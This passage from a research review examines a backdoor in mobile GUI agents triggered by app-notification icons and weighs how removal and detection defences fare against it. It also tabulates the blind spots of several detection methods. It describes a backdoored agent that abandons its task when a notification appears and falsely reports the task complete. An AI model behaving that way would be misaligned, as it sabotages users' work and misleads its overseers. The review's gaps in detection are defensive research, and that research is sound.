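Luo and colleagues say that their notification backdoor evades eight established defences. They tested it against only three, on OdysseyAgent-Random. They ruled out four others because those methods need a list of target classes, and a fifth because it would take more than 1,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning the agent once.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Correct steps on clean tasks |
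|---|---|---|
| None | 90.19% | 71.25% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 86.42% | 73.91% |
| Fine-pruning | 88.87% | 70.00% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 89.20% | 73.40% |

Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on clean data before fine-tuning the model. Neural Attention Distillation retrains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. All three defences are designed to remove a backdoor, not to detect one. The results therefore show that the backdoor is hard to remove in these ways, but give little evidence about whether a defender could detect it.

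Clean fine-tuning had a much larger effect on Ye and colleagues' noise-patch backdoor in the smaller model with a frozen encoder. Luo and colleagues' agent may be more resistant because of its separation training, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

The separation training could also help a defender. In its most successful setting, it made screenshots cluster almost perfectly by icon. Such clusters would be unusual in an ordinary agent, so a defender could look for them by showing a suspect agent notifications from many common apps. The defender could also check whether an icon changes the agent's action. Luo and colleagues measured the clusters before the final stage of backdoor training, and no one has tested either check on the finished agents.

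### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, no detection method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. An attacker can use a feature that is already present but rare in the training data. Some triggers require no change to the data. For example, a tennis ball works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet.

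*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to models that nobody had poisoned but that still had patterns acting as triggers. The silhouette scores of image sets with these triggers overlapped those of clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. Activation clustering found no distinctive split, possibly because no attacker had added a group of mislabelled images to the training data.

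Defenders can reply that their assumptions are often reasonable. Spectral signatures assumes that poisoned images form a distinct minority within a class, and Neural Cleanse assumes that an unusually small change is enough to make the model predict the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* concludes that detection needs some assumptions. A method's success therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit the attack, and none of these methods can guarantee separation against an adversary who expects the test.

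App icons are hard to detect as triggers because they belong on phone screens, so the image itself doesn't look suspicious. A defender can still examine how an icon affects the agent's behaviour. If a TikTok notification makes an agent abandon a task and report it as complete, the agent needs repair whether or not someone planted the behaviour. But the defender has to know what the agent should have done, since opening a new message might be sabotage during one task and the right action during another.

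### What a negative result means for a small trigger

| Method | A negative result is evidence against | It doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | A sizeable poisoned group that the model represents very differently from the rest of its class | A rarer or weakly learned trigger, even one that a probe could separate |
| Activation clustering | Two clearly different groups under one label | A trigger as slight as a single pixel, or a natural feature that acts as a trigger |
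| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that sends nearly every image to one of a few target classes | Triggers for most classes at once, or for actions that the defender didn't test |
| DetectViT | A trigger in the tested image that strongly disrupts attention | A backdoor whose trigger was absent from that image, or a plain icon that affects attention less |
| Weight scan | A faint, distributed trigger such as WaNet's | A local patch of any size |
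| DBOM | One of the triggers in its library | Any other trigger |
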